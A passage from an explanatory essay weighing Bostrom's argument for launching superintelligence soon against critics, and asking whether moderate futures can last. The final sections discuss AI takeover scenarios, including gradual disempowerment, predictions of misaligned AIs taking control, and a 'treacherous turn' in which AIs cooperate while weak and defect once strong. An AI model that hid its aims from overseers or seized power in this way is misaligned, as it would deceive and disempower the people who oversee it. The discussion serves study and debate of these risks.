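The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper was a shock coming from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He objects that most people would never accept a large risk of universal death in exchange for a very long life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The surgery analogy is weak here because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent.

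Häggström also expects Bostrom to avoid responsibility for the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one ethical view. Readers made similar complaints online. Some argued that the conclusion follows almost automatically once an author ignores future generations and assumes that only AI can greatly extend life. Others pointed out that existing people care whether humanity survives.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position and so deserves study. He added that some of his earlier papers were just as one-sided in the other direction, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it defends the presentation less well, because he states the surgery analogy as a fact about superintelligence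 rather than a conclusion that follows from one ethical view. He had planned a matching analysis that counted future generations, but left it out for length and said it might never get done.

The omission makes a large difference. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Under that proposal, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the acceptable delay grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

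The simple model also leaves out who gets the extra years. Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch killed 97 per cent of people and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, which is an improvement on 40 by the model's measure, though few people would agree. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which several readers thought a serious possibility.

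Another common objection was that Bostrom presents a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation, because medicine, narrower AI systems and wiser institutions could all improve life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that technical progress had been slow so far. He models a sharp fall in death rates before launch, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If ordinary medicine could soon raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall only from 97 to 93 per cent, but the best delay in the 50 per cent example would grow from about 9 years to 17. The objection is therefore stronger against launching soon than against launching at all.

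### Has he changed his mind?

Bostrom has become more willing to recommend going ahead. According to the description of *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a May episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, he believes "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". He also seems more confident that human-level AI is coming. In 2014 he stressed that it might not arrive this century, but by September 2025 he thought the world was on track towards it and said "It's all happening now" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

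Bostrom shows little sign of thinking the danger has shrunk. In the timing paper, he writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk". Häggström, who strongly opposes the paper's conclusion, also finds no retreat in it from the view that superintelligence could well cause human extinction. But Bostrom gives no estimate of his own and works through starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, so the paper doesn't show whether he has revised the odds he implied in 2014.

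The clearest change is in whose interests Bostrom has chosen to analyse. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made existential catastrophe less likely. That is compatible with the 2026 paper's conclusion about people alive today, because a delay that deprives them of their chance of a much longer life may still benefit the far larger number who could live later.

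## Whether a moderate outcome could last

To support his claim on page 25, Bostrom needs a reason to think that the futures between catastrophe and utopia won't last. He had worked on that question five years before *Superintelligence*, in an argument about technology in general.

### Why he expects a plateau to end

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts possible futures into four families. In *extinction*, humanity dies out without a successor. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a *plateau*, civilisation stays near today's level, or rises somewhat further and then stops. In *posthumanity*, technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition, for example by making lives many times longer.

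Bostrom thinks the two moderate outcomes, recurrent collapse and plateau, become less likely the longer the period considered. For collapse to recur forever, its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. In each cycle, people could also escape the pattern or die out.

Bostrom then asks what could hold technology at a plateau. The laws of physics don't appear to forbid a posthuman condition. If reaching it takes a long series of feasible steps, people may need a long time but can still do it. Some technologies might prove too complex to build, but a plateau would require this to be true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. People could also ban further development, but the ban would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce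 it might itself transform human life.

Suppose a civilisation on a plateau has a constant 1 per cent chance of leaving it each century. The chance that it is still there after n centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 100 centuries, roughly the time since farming began, and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The result depends heavily on assuming a constant rate, which means that a society is no more secure after 50,000 years of stability than at the start. If the chance of leaving the moderate state halved every century instead, the civilisation would have only about a 2 per cent chance of ever leaving it. Bostrom makes the same allowance for recurrent collapse, which is certain to end unless the chance of breaking the cycle falls towards zero quickly enough.

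Even if a civilisation is certain to leave the plateau eventually, that may not matter much in practice. Suppose its chance of leaving is 1 per cent in the first century, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. It is then certain to leave eventually, but it still has an 87 per cent chance of being there after a million centuries. Bostrom's example of a society that might become this secure is a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve itself.

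In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) also find it unlikely that anything like present civilisation will persist into the distant future. They rely especially on slow astronomical changes, such as the ageing of the Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Most people would be satisfied with a moderate outcome that lasted until then.

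The 2009 argument also does not by itself establish the claim on page 25, because the four families describe how developed a civilisation is, whereas the expert survey asked how good the outcome would be. A society whose members lived for a thousand years would be posthuman, but it could still be unjust, quarrelsome and only moderately happy. Bostrom therefore needs a further reason to think that advanced technology tends to make the future either extremely good or extremely bad.

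### From many powers to one

A singleton could provide that reason. If one decision-maker had nearly complete control over nature and no rivals, the future would depend largely on what it wanted.

In his 2005 essay, Bostrom expects a singleton partly because people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance, lie detection and communication could make a singleton easier to form. A project with a decisive lead in AI could form one alone, or governments could form one together to prevent arms races. A disaster might persuade them, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

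He also acknowledges that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people might resist a world power if they thought it too dangerous. The historical trend is also less clear than he suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. International bodies have multiplied in the same period, but none can overrule a great power.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient singleton that was careful about existential risks and had no opponents could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. If so, a civilisation that stays permanently at a middling level probably lacks unity, caution or the wish to expand.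 However, a wise singleton that could expand might be content not to.

Several powers might also acquire superintelligence at once. Bostrom examines this *multipolar outcome* assuming that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with secure property rights and little regulation. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post from the reading group, summarises the chapter as saying that wages would fall to about the cost of the machines. If a machine could do a job for $2 an hour, employers would have no reason to pay a person much more, even if that person needed $5 an hour to live. Owners of capital could become extremely rich, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution.

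*Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that machines will always complement some human work. He expects people who are good at working with them to grow rich and employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants. This is plausible while machines lack some useful human ability. Wages seem less likely to hold up once machines can do all the same work for less, unless customers specifically want a human.

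Even generous redistribution might not last, because digital minds could copy themselves. If total wealth grew a millionfold and everyone shared it equally, but the number of minds with a claim to a share doubled every month, each would have about as much after 20 months as before the boom. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that human population growth would eventually have the same effect if present conditions never changed, because groups that want large families would outgrow the rest. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average.

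One remedy is to require parents, or whoever copies a digital mind, to provide for the new mind from their own resources. But somebody would have to enforce the rule everywhere, since a power that ignored it could outgrow its rivals. This is one reason a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. Bostrom describes two ways it could later become a singleton. A second technological leap could give one of the superintelligent powers a decisive advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

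The economic argument is strong if its assumptions hold, but governments could undermine several of them by regulating copying, taxing capital or slowing the introduction of machines. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued that many competing powers are more likely than one, would reject the idea that a multipolar world is just a stage on the way to a singleton. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) describes a world of trillions of competing AIs as "fairly underexplored", while the singleton scenario is much better understood.

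### When a comfortable future counts as a catastrophe

A singleton could be neutral, as Bostrom says, and a neutral one might last as long as a good or bad one. That looks like a stable moderate outcome, unless the singleton left humanity's potential almost entirely unused forever. By his definition, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if life was pleasant.

*Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's estimate that the matter and energy within humanity's eventual reach could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, each for a century, there would be about 10¹⁷ lives. Anyone who measures humanity's potential by the number of good lives would have to say that almost all of it would be lost in this long and peaceful future.

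The table applies the definition to four futures.

| Future | Life for the people in it | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation collapses, most people die, and the survivors rebuild it completely | Terrible for several generations | No, because the loss is not permanent |
| A prosperous society stays on Earth and never develops further | Comfortable | Yes, if its unused potential was large |
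| A singleton looks after people but puts nearly all its resources to worthless use | Comfortable | Yes |
| Civilisation permanently achieves 60 per cent of what it could have | Very good | Probably not, but Bostrom sets no exact limit for a "drastic" loss |

Bostrom's definition of an extreme outcome could explain part of his disagreement with the experts. A forecaster might give 20 per cent to a future close to the best possible, 15 per cent to extinction or brutal tyranny, 30 per cent to a comfortable world that permanently wastes nearly all its potential, and 35 per cent to everything else. If she classes the comfortable world as "on balance good", the extreme outcomes total 35 per cent, close to the average among AI researchers. Under Bostrom's definition they total 65 per cent, and she shares his polarised outlook without having changed her expectations.

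The questionnaire mentioned existential catastrophe, but many respondents may have taken that to mean extinction. Bostrom's claim is therefore less surprising and less alarming than it sounds, because many people would gladly accept some of the futures he counts as bad.

### The case for slow change under human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. Researchers must first invent a method, companies must then build useful products with it, and customers must adopt those products and reorganise their work. Each stage can only go so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge throughout, with controlling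 AI systems becoming a growing part of their jobs.

Air traffic control shows how slow modernisation can be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes. A more intelligent computer wouldn't remove the institutional obstacles. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, and a laboratory breakthrough wouldn't refute it.

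This is a serious challenge to Bostrom's account of how intelligence leads to power. If an AI needs factories, permits, customers and human cooperation, people have many opportunities to notice a problem and stop it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly, disputing both the claimed speed limits on advanced AI and the prediction that it will spread slowly. It also denies that people could rely on controlling AI systems without giving them the right goals.

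However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the moderate world would last. They describe a median outcome for the foreseeable future and write of what follows, "We do not know." Someone could accept their whole account of the next fifty years and still agree with Bostrom about the next fifty thousand. They disagree with him mainly about how a transition would happen and how much time people would have to influence it.

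They have also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide says the framework holds even if this happens, because improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

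By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were saying in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability but need "serious reforms" to keep working. They announced a research organisation to study how fast AI spreads, what holds it back and how society could become more resilient. If they are right, a moderate outcome can last, but only if people continually work to maintain it.

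### Catastrophe without a takeoff, survival without success

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that similarly slow change could end in catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that depends on AI companies for its revenue may favour those companies over voters. Even if no AI planned a takeover, people could lose their influence through a series of individually reasonable decisions, until they could no longer win it back.

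States funded largely by oil offer a partial comparison. Many of them depend little on taxing their citizens and are less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive for accountability, though Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers.

If people could lose control through gradual disempowerment, slow change gives less reason to expect safety. Someone can therefore reject fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage and still think Bostrom's bad extreme is possible. Whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterward. Many people would hesitate to call it one if humans lived well and the AIs in charge made good use of the future.

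William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue instead in their *Better Futures* essays (2025) that humanity could well survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. A society might be rich and peaceful but mistreat digital minds, for instance, or divide up the resources of space badly, and a single such mistake could lose most of the value. If value is the product of five factors, a society that gets each one 60 per cent right achieves only 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the best possible result.

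If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of the best possible value on average, the expected value is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

A moderate outcome is therefore most plausible on an ordinary understanding of good and bad. A world at 8 per cent of its potential might be far better to live in than the present one, and it might last, but it could still count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It is also debatable whether the five factors should be multiplied. If they were added instead, the same society would achieve 60 per cent of its potential.

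### What evidence could settle the matter

One key disagreement is whether competition would destroy a balance among several powers or institutions could maintain it. The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Slow adoption of past technologies supports Narayanan and Kapoor, while the economics of cheap copying supports Bostrom. Both sides could learn from what happens when AI can do most of the work in an industry. If wages collapsed, and governments that tried to tax or regulate AI companies kept giving way to those that didn't, that would support Bostrom and Kulveit. If governments kept enforcing their rules and ordinary people shared in the gains, that would support the other side, though a few good decades couldn't show that the balance would last for millennia.

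Self-improving AI would put the institutions under much greater strain. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first results, but the researchers also report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check. If agents began to pass the open-ended tests and society still changed slowly, the case that external bottlenecks limit the pace of change would be much stronger.

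People also disagree about whether early choices would become permanent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the challenges of a rapid transition as "forks in the road" that would arrive faster than institutions can deliberate. Past regimes eventually changed, partly because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. An AI that enforced a constitution would not grow old, and it might keep the same goals indefinitely. Nobody has yet observed such a system. If a government gave an AI powers that later governments couldn't take back, that would be strong evidence for permanence. It would be evidence against permanence if people repeatedly reversed early decisions after very capable AI was in wide use.

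The key remaining question is how AIs would treat people once AIs greatly outnumbered them. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put this to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. By Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem "pretty nice".

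The friendly behaviour of today's AIs is some evidence that training can produce AIs that care about people. It is weak evidence about AIs that no longer need human approval, because they might make a treacherous turn, cooperating while they are weak and turning against people once they are strong enough. Better evidence would come from cases in which capable AIs could safely have gained power at people's expense, believed nobody was watching, and still declined. If AIs instead became less considerate as people's control over them weakened, a comfortable balance between AIs and people would be unlikely to last.
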